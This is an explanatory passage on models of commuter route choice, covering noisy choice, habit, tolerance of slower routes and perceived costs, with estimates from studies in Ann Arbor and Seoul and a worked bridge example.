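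Congestion offsets most of the mistakes, because when some drivers wrongly avoid the bridge, it becomes faster and attracts others. A planner who counted 58 cars on the bridge would think the theory was accurate, although 42 drivers were on the slower road. In this example the mistakes save time overall, because too many drivers use the bridge in the ordinary equilibrium. On other networks, mistakes could just as easily waste time.

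The value of 0.39 comes from Wu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference of Day-to-Day Traffic Dynamics*, who estimated it from vehicle data in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They studied three pairs of origins and destinations during the evening rush hour on 66 days in spring 2022. For one pair, drivers could leave the city by highway, which took an average of 11.02 minutes, or by local roads, which took 11.90. About 31% took the slower local roads. The sample was small, with about three of these trips a day.

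### Habit and tolerance

Wu and colleagues combined noisy choice with slow learning. In their model, a commuter's perceived travel time moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest travel time each day. They estimated this fraction at 2.4%, so an old impression takes about 29 days to lose half its weight. Such slow learning may explain why real traffic swings less than traffic in the laboratory, since the theory of adjustment predicts that people who react weakly to yesterday's delays are less likely to overshoot.

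The same model did well on one laboratory experiment in which people chose their whole route in advance, but poorly when they learned about conditions on the way and could change their plans. Drivers with navigation apps also get updates on the way and can change route, so a model based only on habit and past experience may not describe them well.

Another explanation is that people accept any route that is good enough. *Fragmented Obedient Equilibria in Routing Games* (2026) describes boundedly rational user equilibrium, in which every route in use takes at most a fixed amount of time longer than the quickest. If drivers in the bridge example accept up to five extra minutes, any load from 50 to 70 on the bridge is such an equilibrium, and the total travel time can be anything from 3,750 to 4,350 minutes. The concept fits the finding that 90% of commuters were within five minutes of the quickest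 route, but its prediction is much less precise.

Drivers may also minimise something other than travel time. Kim and colleagues assume that each driver takes the route with the lowest perceived cost. They estimate each road's cost to that driver with a neural network, using the driver's past driving style, the details of the trip and current traffic. On 131,792 trips in Seoul, the network reproduced drivers' routes better than standard models of route choice.

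This does not show that the drivers were minimising a cost, because almost any sensible route has the lowest cost under some set of perceived costs. Kim and colleagues point out that many different sets can also give the same route the lowest cost, so they keep their estimates close to measured travel times. The assumption that drivers minimise a cost can be tested only by using costs estimated from some trips to predict the routes taken on others.

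Changing the network could help distinguish these explanations. Suppose engineers again make the bridge five minutes faster. In the ordinary equilibrium, ten more drivers use it and the whole gain disappears. With noisy choice and θ = 0.39, about eight more use it, and the crossing ends up almost a minute faster than before. If drivers tolerate a five-minute difference, nobody needs to switch routes, and the 60 bridge users could keep the full five minutes. With strong habits, they would keep most of the gain at first and lose it over several months. Wu and colleagues similarly conclude that a toll's full effect on route choice may not be visible in the first weeks.
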